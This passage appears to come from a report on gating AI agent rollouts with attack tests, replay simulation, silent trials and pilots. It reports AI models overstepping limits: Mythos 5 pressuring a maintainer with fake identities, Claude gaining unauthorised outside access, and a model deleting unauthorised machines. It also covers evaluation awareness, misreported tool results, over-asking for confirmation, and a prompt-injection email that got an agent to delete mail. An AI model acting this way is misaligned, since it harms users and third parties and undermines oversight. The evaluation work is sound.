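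Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence for the same effort, as long as they succeed far more often against unsafe agents than against acceptable ones. For example, suppose a team would break 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails to break an agent, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11, which is about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts in the example above. Suppose another team would break 90% of unsafe agents and 85% of acceptable ones. Because this team breaks nearly every agent, its results do little to separate safe agents from unsafe ones. Its failure gives a ratio of only 0.67, and five failures in a row provide less evidence than one failure by the first team.

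Kaur also warns against counting every message as a trial. If an expert sends 100 messages, basing each on the reply to the last, the whole campaign is one trial. On this view, GPT-Red's 2,638 adaptive attempts against dots count as 100 trials.

To measure how well a test separates safe agents from unsafe ones, a developer has to run it on an agent known to be unsafe, called a *positive control*. OpenAI's results for dots include no such control for GPT-Red, so it is hard to say how much evidence the 100 clean chains provide. If GPT-Red would break an unsafe dot in 5% of chains and an acceptable one in 1%, then 100 clean chains are 0.016 times as likely from the unsafe dot as from the acceptable one. This likelihood ratio is very strong evidence that the dot is acceptable. If the rates are 0.5% and 0.25%, the ratio is 0.78, which is almost no evidence.

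OpenAI used a kind of control for the separate model that reviews dots' actions. It edited records from its employees' dots so that an action in them became forbidden, then measured how many of the forbidden actions the reviewing model caught.

The required likelihood ratio depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe agent would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the agent is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable before testing, Kaur's rule requires a ratio of 0.01 or lower. The shopping agent's developer could ask its testers to attack a deliberately weakened copy of the agent, perhaps one with an older model and no approval step. Suppose they break the copy in 30% of campaigns, and the developer would accept 5% for the real agent. A campaign against the real agent would then fail 70% of the time if the agent were as weak as the copy and 95% of the time if it were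 acceptable, so each failure has a ratio of 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.74. Multiplying the ratios from 16 independent failures in a row gives a result below 0.01, and most companies could afford to run that many campaigns.

Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security firm that may benefit if developers decide they need more skilled testing. The arithmetic is easy to check, though, and Kaur says plainly that the success rates for the teams are illustrative. The main practical difficulty is measuring how often the testers succeed against an acceptable agent. A developer can build an agent that it knows to be unsafe, but it can rarely be sure that it has an acceptable one.

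### Three releases of Claude for Chrome

Even a well-designed attack test can go out of date quickly, as Anthropic found with its browser agent. Claude for Chrome (now Claude in Chrome) reads web pages and can click, type and fill in forms for the user. In August 2025, *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a pilot with 1,000 subscribers to Anthropic's premium Max plan. The company had tried 123 attacks on the agent while it worked without asking for approval, and 23.6% succeeded. In one, an email about "mailbox hygiene" got Claude to delete the user's emails. New safeguards cut the success rate to 11.2%.

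Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". That seems right for a general release. The pilot is easier to justify, because Claude asked for permission by default before making purchases or taking other high-risk actions, and Anthropic blocked it from financial sites and sought users whose work was not sensitive. Anthropic also argued that it needed a pilot to learn what attacks people would face, because internal tests couldn't reproduce the variety of real browsing.

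| Date | Who had access | Attack test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 123 prepared cases | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Adaptive program with 100 attempts per environment | 1.4% with Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 2026 | Subscribers to any paid plan | Stronger attacks from professional testers | 0% to 0.3% with the newest models |

Anthropic widened access as the measured attack success rate fell, but it used a different test each time, so the rates in the last column do not form a single trend. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that the 2026 attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards available in November 2025. That is about 12 times the rate Anthropic had published when it opened the agent to all Max subscribers.

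Changes in the model's settings and in the scoring may account for some of that gap. But the safeguards also did much less against the newer attacks. In November they cut the success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, but on the 2026 test only from 17.6% to 16.7%. They seem to have worked mainly against the kinds of attack Anthropic already knew about. The same could be true of the current safeguards, so the 0% result applies to the attacks of 2026 and may not last. An Anthropic help page gives a success rate below 0.08% for another model, Opus 4.8, but that test combines attack techniques the company already knows to be effective.

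Two of Anthropic's choices are worth copying. It retired its original test once no attack succeeded against its newest models, since a test that every version passes can't show which is safer. It also ran the new test on the old setup, which showed how much the earlier figure had depended on the attacks used.

The 2026 release gave the agent more authority as well as more users. Claude now acts without asking by default, while a separate program checks each action and blocks any that don't match the user's request. Anthropic was already testing the agent without approvals in August 2025, so its attack results covered the authority it later made standard. None of the three announcements gives the number of real attacks that users encountered.

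### When a test reaches real people

Testing an agent's ability to do harm can itself cause harm. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was measuring how well models could break into a simulated computer network and find a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs.

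Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI identified. Those 17 actions occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

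AISI had left the internet open to the agents, so they had not escaped from the test environment. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had made the task look impossible to solve within its limits. One agent left accounts and messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them. The runs were therefore not independent, and counting them as 122 separate trials would overstate the evidence.

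A developer can't rely on the model to stop when it reaches a real target. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

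Test operators can also be wrong about whether an environment is sealed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In these tests, which an outside company had built, Claude was told that it had no internet access when it did. Anthropic reported three of the cases in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts, then found the fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed.

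Both organisations have since tightened their rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to run hacking tests without internet access by default and to check before each test that the environment is sealed. It also asks them to confirm that the task can be solved, state its limits as instructions, and use a live monitor that ends any run that crosses those limits. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its work about two months later. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, recommends short-lived credentials and warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

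Attack tests on a shopping agent are less dangerous, since nobody asks it to hack anything, but a successful attack could still send a real email or spend real money. The developer should use inboxes for invented people, a mail server that can't deliver outside the test, and copies of shops with cards that can't be charged. The developer also needs to watch the runs as they happen. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the security alert, but the unsanctioned activity had already gone on for three days.

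## Running the agent on past or live work without letting it act

A pilot shows how often an agent goes wrong in ordinary use, which attack tests don't, but the agent's mistakes affect real users. After the attack tests and before the pilot, a developer can run the agent on real work while blocking its actions. The developer can replay recorded work to see what the new agent would do next, which OpenAI calls *deployment simulation*. The developer can also run the agent on live work and keep the output hidden, which hospitals call a *silent trial*.

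### Forecasting a release from old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, described the replay method in June 2026 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the current model and cut each one off just after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
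4. Freeze the list of misbehaviours and the instructions for grading them, and record how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare.

The fourth step makes the method suitable for a gate, since the developer commits itself to numbers that real use can prove wrong.

The team tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). It removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the results provide little evidence about either. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to falsely claiming to have finished a task.

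The team registered the main GPT-5.4 forecasts after the release. It registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the launch, and registered a second set on 20 April. The second set was still blind, because no one on the team looked at the results until the next day, but a developer at a gate would not have had those extra weeks to improve the simulation.

### How accurate the forecasts were

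The simplest forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with evidence OpenAI already used, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts predicted it correctly in seven.

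Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No model failed any of the difficult prompts on that subject, so the prompts could not predict whether the rate would rise or fall. The gap was narrower in the other ten cases, where the prompts were right seven times and the simulation nine times. The extremism result also shows that a test can stop being useful once every model passes it. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of extremist content in real use rose more than fivefold while the score on the difficult prompts stayed perfect.

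Forecasting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results from Williams and colleagues, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
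| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

Overall, the simulation's forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. The team scored each method by how surprising the real counts would be if its forecasts were true, so large misses on common misbehaviours mattered most. The simulation's success in the first row and its failure in the second nearly cancel out, and the third row puts it behind overall. If the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well about 66% of the time (p = 0.66).

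Many of the rates barely changed, so a forecast of "no change" was hard to beat. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation was closer than that forecast eight times. That is encouraging, but a developer can't know before the release which categories will change that much.

The forecast was least accurate for the third row, which Williams and colleagues call *calculator hacking*. It was 21 times too low, and it predicted a fall when the rate tripled. If OpenAI had set a ceiling of 10 cases per 100,000 replies and relied on the forecast, it would have approved a model whose rate turned out to be three and a half times the ceiling.

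Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the third step works. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team's automated audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have found it before the release. But this is a single retrospective success, and the behaviour was fairly common.

### Where the errors came from

To trace the errors, the team simulated GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own conversations. Because the users' requests were the same, any gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the replica of ChatGPT. The replica caused most of the large errors, and without those the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

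Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from what ChatGPT runs on, which they have since fixed. Tools are a more lasting problem. If a conversation from January included a web search, the same search in April may return different pages, so the new model would not be responding to the same information as the old one.

By July, the replica had improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the replica's median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misbehaviour such as deceiving the user. To reduce the effect of the remaining error, OpenAI compared simulations of the new and old models, because a fault that affects both equally cancels out.

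However, OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. A developer that relies on forecasts at its rollout gates should keep the old setup running until it has checked them, so that it can learn how far to trust later forecasts.

### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, which makes the measured rate of misbehaviour too low. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. Replay should reduce it, since the conversations are real up to the last reply.

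Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify each conversation as real use or a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% across six groups of ordinary evaluations. It seems to have recognized most of the evaluations from obvious clues in their format, such as exam-style questions.

The team also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how it would be graded or monitored. Such thoughts appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of simulated ones, and between 0.8% and 76% of the ordinary evaluations. These figures would miss a model that noticed the test but didn't write about it.

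### Replaying work that changes the outside world

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. An agent's next step may delete a file or send an email, so letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. The original systems will also have changed since the task was recorded.

Williams and colleagues dealt with this by using another language model to simulate the tools. When the agent issues a command, the simulator writes the response the real tool would plausibly have given. They tried it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model saw the start of each task and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one.

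With a basic simulator, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator four aids:

- the record of the original task;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a searchable store of past commands and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

With all four, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing. The team had spent eight rounds tuning both the simulator and the judge's instructions. In later releases, with a newer judge, the simulated version won about 42% of the time, so it was convincing but not perfect.

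Coding suits this kind of test fairly well, because a developer can save a copy of the code and restore it later. The developer of a shopping agent could save the user's inbox and the shop's pages, but if the agent asked the shop a question that nobody had asked at the time, the developer would have to invent the reply.

There is some evidence that agent replay predicts real behaviour. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the replay simulation suggested that the model would take seriously objectionable actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its staff used the model. In one case, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on them. The test was not entirely independent, though, because some of the replayed tasks came from staff using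 an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later comparison. Before releasing Astra, the model that dots launched with, OpenAI replayed 54,218 staff coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitoring model checked for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. It flagged 34 of Astra's tasks (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%), a reduction of 53%. With so few flags, the true reduction could plausibly be from 30% to 69%. Although Astra did better overall, it searched for login credentials more often than Sol.

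Evaluation awareness was a bigger problem here than in chat. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed signs of it, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That answers part of the objection, but the same system card reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that Astra recognised tests without mentioning it in its reasoning. The critique also points out that Astra's lead over Sol was much smaller in realistic settings than in OpenAI's most artificial tests.

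OpenAI treats the result as a signal about risk inside the company, since outside users have different work and systems. The tasks also all involved coding, so the result is little evidence of how Astra behaves when a dot uses it to cancel a subscription.

Replay has another weakness for agents that work for long periods. The earlier turns in each record come from the old model, so replay doesn't show how the new model handles the results of its own earlier decisions. In OpenAI's tests of dots, oversteps became more common as tasks accumulated in one workspace, and replaying only the last turn could miss that pattern.

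### Developers and auditors without private records

A company launching its first agent has no past conversations to replay, and outside auditors rarely have access to a developer's records. Williams and colleagues therefore tried a public substitute, WildChat, which contains conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to have their conversations published in exchange for free use of ChatGPT.

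The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using them to pick the better-behaved of two models gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor could use these forecasts to spot a large problem but not to enforce a precise limit on the rate of misbehaviour. Auditors also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Without it, the average error for misbehaviour such as deception rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though that difference could be due to chance.

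Public chats are a poor substitute for records of errands, and the team did not test them for agents. The shopping agent's developer could instead collect the 3,000 tasks required for the first gate by asking its staff to record their own errands for a few weeks. If the agent stays within its scope in all 3,000, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one overstep per 1,000 tasks. With 500 staff each giving it one task a day, that could still mean an overstep every two days. This is probably acceptable among employees who know they are testing it, but not among customers.

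### Harms too rare to appear in a replay

OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The invented shopping agent takes about 140 actions per user-month, so its ceiling for wrong orders is one in 14,000 actions, which a large replay could check. Counting errors in a replay can't establish that the agent stays under its ceilings for misdirected messages, at one in 1.4 million actions, or fraud, at one in 140 million.

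One way to reach rarer events is to make them common on purpose and then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply it to harmful replies. They alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample replies from that version, and give each harmful reply a weight:

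weight = probability of the reply from the real model ÷ probability of the reply from the unsafe version

Adding up the weights of the harmful replies and dividing by the total number of replies gives an estimate of the real model's harm rate.

For example, suppose the real model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives one in ten. A developer that sampled 500 replies from the real model would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful replies. If it sampled 500 from the unsafe version instead, it would see about 50. If each of those 50 were 1,000 times less likely to come from the real model, each would get a weight of 0.001. The estimate would be 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the real model's rate.

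In their experiments, Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also showed that testing a single reply per prompt can mislead. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when sampled once per request, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request. Harmless-looking changes in wording could also shift the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one request may not hold for a paraphrase.

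The method is some way from being usable on a shopping agent. The experiments covered small models that answer a single question without reasoning first, and the method requires access to the model's internals, which outside auditors often lack. If the unsafe version rarely produces the particular harm that the real model would, the estimate will usually be too low. Even a tenfold or twentyfold saving would not be enough to reach the fraud ceiling.

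No sampling method can make up for situations missing from the records. For example, if the old agent had no wallet, the records will contain no payments.

### Silent trials in hospitals

In a silent trial, software runs on each new patient while staff treat the patient as usual without seeing its output. Researchers later compare the output with what happened. This tests the software on current cases in the setting where it will be used. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) also call this a "shadow trial" in *Artificial intelligence in context*.

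*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of this kind that caught a complete failure. The model used ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys had a blockage that would need surgery. On images held back from the original data, it scored 0.90 on a standard measure of ranking, meaning that it rated a blocked kidney as more likely to be blocked than an unblocked one 90% of the time.

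The team then ran the model silently on 523 kidneys between August and December 2020. The score fell to 0.50, no better than chance, and the model flagged every kidney as blocked. The researchers first suspected a difference in the patients, who were younger than those in the original data, but adjusting for age and for which kidney was affected raised the score only to 0.51. The main cause was that the new images were PNG files, while the original ones were JPEGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the score to about 0.85.

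The researchers had found this fix by experimenting on the first trial's data, so they needed new data to confirm it. They retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where it scored 0.91 to 0.92. As with OpenAI's replica, the worst fault was in the software around the model. Testing on more of the original images would not have revealed this fault, because they were all in the old format.

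Hiding the output also keeps the comparison fair. At Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, researchers ran a model silently on 1,052 admissions over six months to predict how long each child would stay, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. If doctors had seen a prediction of four days, they might have planned discharge for the fourth day, making the prediction come true.

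The same secrecy means that a silent trial can't show whether the software helps anyone. The kidney model's final version would still have flagged nearly half of the unblocked kidneys. Doctors might have ordered needless tests in response, or learned to ignore the model, and the trial couldn't show which. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, which describes a silent run in the English health service, lists as an advantage that radiologists couldn't rely too heavily on output they never saw. This protected patients during the trial, but it also kept the researchers from measuring how much radiologists would have relied on the output. *DEPLOYR*, an account of software for running models inside medical records, treats the effect on patients or on the hospital's work as the ultimate test.

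Silent trials also have no agreed method. A review led by researchers in Adelaide found huge variation in methods and measures and a lack of clear guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). A developer that borrows the idea should therefore specify in its gate table the length of the trial, the number of cases and the passing score.

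### Shadow running an agent

The shopping agent's developer could run a silent trial on its staff's own errands. With each person's consent, the agent would read the live inbox, visit the shops and prepare an order. Software would record and block the order, and the person would do the errand themselves. Reviewers could then see, for example, that the agent had chosen a size 41 shoe when the person bought a 42.

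Shadow running avoids some of replay's problems because the agent sees real, current prices, web pages and emails. It also shows how often malicious emails reach ordinary inboxes, which attack tests can't.

However, blocking an action often ends the useful part of the record. If the agent tries to ask a shop about delivery times, it gets no answer, and the developer doesn't learn what the agent would have done next. The developer could simulate the shop's reply, but would then face the same difficulty as in replay.

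Reading and browsing can also have consequences. Opening a link may confirm a subscription or show a spammer that an address is in use, and putting the last pair of shoes in a basket may stop somebody else from buying them. The developer should therefore block every action except a short list it has checked, rather than blocking only payments and outgoing messages.

When the agent chooses differently from the person, it has not always made a mistake. It may have found the same shoes for less, for example. Somebody has to judge the differences, preferably without knowing which choice was the agent's.

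People also behave differently when they do the errand themselves. They don't have to explain what they want, so the developer learns nothing about how the agent handles an instruction as vague as "get the usual". They also never see an approval screen, so these runs can't test whether staff refuse wrong orders. Staff must refuse 59 out of 59 planted wrong orders before the shopping agent can enter its pilot.

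## Choosing pilot users and checking that results carry over

The gate table sets the shopping agent's pilot at 10,000 users but does not specify who they are, and the same agent can do well with one group and badly with another.

### Staff, volunteers, subscribers and the public

Users differ in how well they understand the agent, why they use it, how closely anyone supervises them, and what tasks, emails and websites they expose it to.

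| Group | How they tend to differ | Good evidence about | Poor evidence about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Skilled; want the product to succeed; can get help from the engineers | Obvious faults; whether the logs record what happened | Vague instructions; careless approvals |
| Volunteers | Curious and forgiving; nobody supervises them | The variety of tasks people attempt | How many people will use it; reluctant users |
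| Paying subscribers | Heavy users who expect value for money | Harm rates in regular use | Occasional users; people with little money |
| General public | Every level of skill; some want to cheat or embarrass the company | Actual harm rates after release | Whether the release was safe, until it has happened |

Differences in exposure to attacks between pilot users and later users are easy to overlook. A company's mail filters may delete most malicious emails before a staff member's agent can read them, so a staff stage without incidents may be partly due to the filters. Income also affects how much harm a mistake does. A mistaken $40 order is probably just a nuisance to someone who can afford OpenAI's Pro plan, but it could leave a poorer user on the cheaper Plus plan short of money for the week.

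A developer can make its pilot group more like the general public by inviting people at random from its whole customer list. People can still decline, but the developer knows who they are and can check how they differ from those who accepted.

### The AI Overviews trial

Problems can go unfixed even after a very large volunteer pilot, as happened with Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. In May 2023, Google began offering an early version to people who signed up. Google said people used the summaries billions of times in this trial. It launched them across the US on 14 May 2024, and within two weeks users were sharing screenshots of summaries that recommended putting glue in pizza sauce and eating a small rock every day.

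Liz Reid, Google's head of search, published the company's explanation on 30 May. Google had run adversarial tests, tried samples of typical queries and tested the feature on part of its normal search traffic. But Reid wrote that none of this quite matched having millions of people try new searches, some of which seemed designed to produce errors. The advice about rocks came from a satirical article, and almost nobody had asked about eating rocks before the screenshots spread. Google then limited the use of satire and forum posts in the summaries and improved its detection of nonsensical questions.

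Reid also reported that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with a summary had produced a violation of Google's content policies. Those policies cover harmful and obscene material, so this is not the rate of wrong answers.

The volunteers did not ask the same questions as the public, so their billions of uses were weaker evidence than the rule of three would suggest, and more volunteers of the same kind would have added little. The shopping agent's developer should pay a few people to make absurd requests and try to embarrass the company, because its attack tests focus on theft and leaked data.

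### AI tutors in four settings

Several trials of AI tutors measured how much results depend on the setting. These tutors mostly answer questions rather than take actions, but the researchers tested them in ordinary teaching and recorded who used them.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose half of 48 maths classes to use Google's Gemini tutor in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Teachers wrote the lessons and led class discussions, while students worked with Gemini in pairs. In the Gemini classes, 69% of students reached the 12 hours of use the researchers had asked for. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The true gain could plausibly be between 0.03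 and 0.49 standard deviations.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found much smaller effects in a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Oreopoulos and Low randomly assigned 28 of 53 year groups to practise maths on the Khan Academy website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo one click away. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as they would expect from the website without the tutor. In the second year, 96% of the students tried Khanmigo, but the typical student sent it a message on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but there was no detectable change in how often students used it.

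In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder chose to "anchor on" the larger number, 0.14, which is the estimated gain from a full year of active participation. That figure is useful to a teacher who can make sure students take part. A developer deciding whether to expand needs the smaller estimate, because a release gives people access without making them use the product.

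The University of Maryland ran something close to a gate. Its provost asked for a trial of a study assistant the university had built before all 40,000 students got it, according to Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, studied 2,379 students taught by 30 instructors, half of whom added the assistant to their courses. In comparisons between sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, and less certain. The estimated losses were more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

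In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) doubts that the assistant caused this, because only about 15% of the students with access ever used it. If the whole effect came through those students, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 ÷ 0.15), which is hardly believable. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* reports that the findings held even for students who never used the tool. Instructors or students may have changed their habits because the assistant was available, or the 15 instructors who received it may have happened to grade more strictly. Bartanen's doubts about the size of the effect are persuasive, but the low uptake is a direct count, and a developer would want to know about it before a release.

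*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. The researchers encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own classes, and scores in exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations among 7,200 students. At Maryland, by contrast, only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving it. The trials also differed in their subjects and in how they measured learning, so the design of the tools may not explain the whole gap.

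In more controlled conditions, AI tutors can match human tutors. *StudentBench* (2026) assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains on the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam. The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, described a related problem after working with seven medical AI products in a programme called AI Airlock. Its report, *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026), found that real-world performance "can be difficult to replicate in controlled settings". The report gives no figure for the difference, but the tutor trials suggest how large it can be.

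### Low uptake makes an agent look safer

Low uptake affects evidence of harm as well as benefit. Suppose only 15% of the shopping agent's 10,000 pilot users ever give it a task. The pilot then contains 1,500 user-months of real use, but the developer may still divide the number of harms by 10,000, which understates the rate of harm among people who use the agent.

The gate's limit of 83 wrong orders assumes 10,000 user-months. If only 1,500 users were active during the month, 83 wrong orders would be a rate of 5.5 per 100 user-months, more than five times the ceiling. A pilot with no misdirected messages would also be weaker evidence, because the upper bound on their rate would rise from 3 to 20 per 10,000 user-months. The developer should therefore count only people who used the agent during the month, and report separately how many did not.

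### The five RE-AIM measures

Implementation scientists have a standard framework, RE-AIM, for measuring more than whether a programme works. The name stands for reach, effectiveness, adoption, implementation and maintenance. *Understanding and applying the RE-AIM framework* (Holtrop, Estabrooks and colleagues, 2021) counts more than 700 publications that use it. The last column of the table applies the framework to the shopping agent.

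| Measure | Meaning | What the developer would record |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | How many eligible people take part, and how well they represent the rest | Who accepts the invitation; who uses the agent each week |
| Effectiveness | The effect on people, including harms and differences between groups | Time saved and wrong orders, by group |
| Adoption | How many organisations and staff take it up, and how well they represent the rest | Which shops and banks accept the agent's orders and payments |
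| Implementation | Whether people deliver it as planned, what they change and what it costs | How carefully users check orders; which settings they change; support costs |
| Maintenance | Whether the effects and the programme last | Use, checking and wrong orders after 6, 12 and 24 months |

Evaluators of a consumer product can easily miss how far businesses have adapted to agents. If the pilot's users mostly buy from five large shops that have adapted their checkouts for agents, a low error rate there is little evidence that the agent will work well at thousands of small shops with unusual forms.

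A 28-day pilot can't measure maintenance, which researchers ideally follow for at least one to two years. This is a serious gap because the MHRA warns that people may check AI output less closely as it proves reliable. The developer can't wait two years at every gate, but it can keep following the pilot users after expanding the rollout. With their consent, it could plant a few wrong orders each month and cancel any that they approve. Pilot users got the agent first, so if they start approving wrong orders in their fifth month, the developer has some warning before most users reach that point.

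### Smaller benefits at larger scale

Programmes often work less well once they grow. *How effective are physical activity interventions when they are scaled-up* (Lane, McCrabb and colleagues, 2021) reviews ten exercise and health programmes that organisers had expanded after a successful randomised trial. Six had comparable measurements from before and after the expansion. The expanded versions had between 25% and 132% of the original effect, with a median of 58.8%. The paper also cites an earlier review of obesity programmes, where the median was 51.3%.

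Part of this loss may be a statistical effect. The review included only programmes whose original trial had found a significant benefit, and some of those trials probably overestimated it by luck. Repeating those trials at the same size would then also have shown a smaller effect. But delivery also changes, since a larger programme may have less money per person or less experienced staff. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal blame obstacles in schools, such as technical problems and crowded timetables, more than the learning software itself.

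Harm may not shrink when the benefit does. Suppose the shopping agent saves pilot users an hour a month and makes one wrong order per 200 user-months, so users gain 200 hours for each wrong order. If the saving falls to 58.8% of its original size and the error rate stays the same, they gain about 118 hours per wrong order. Six exercise programmes are a poor basis for predicting exactly how much benefit an agent would lose, but a developer should check that the expansion would still be worthwhile if the benefit halved.

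Researchers can find out why a benefit shrinks by using a *hybrid design*, which studies a programme's effect and its delivery together. Implementation scientists distinguish three types. Type 1 mainly tests the effect while collecting information about delivery, type 2 tests both equally, and type 3 mainly compares delivery methods while tracking the effect.

Type 1 suits the shopping agent's first pilot, when nobody yet knows whether the agent helps. In the stage with 60,000 users, the developer could use type 2 by also comparing two approval screens, one with a single button and one that requires users to type the total. At Maryland, comparing the assistant's two modes could have shown whether guiding students would have prevented the fall in grades.

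### What changes with volume alone

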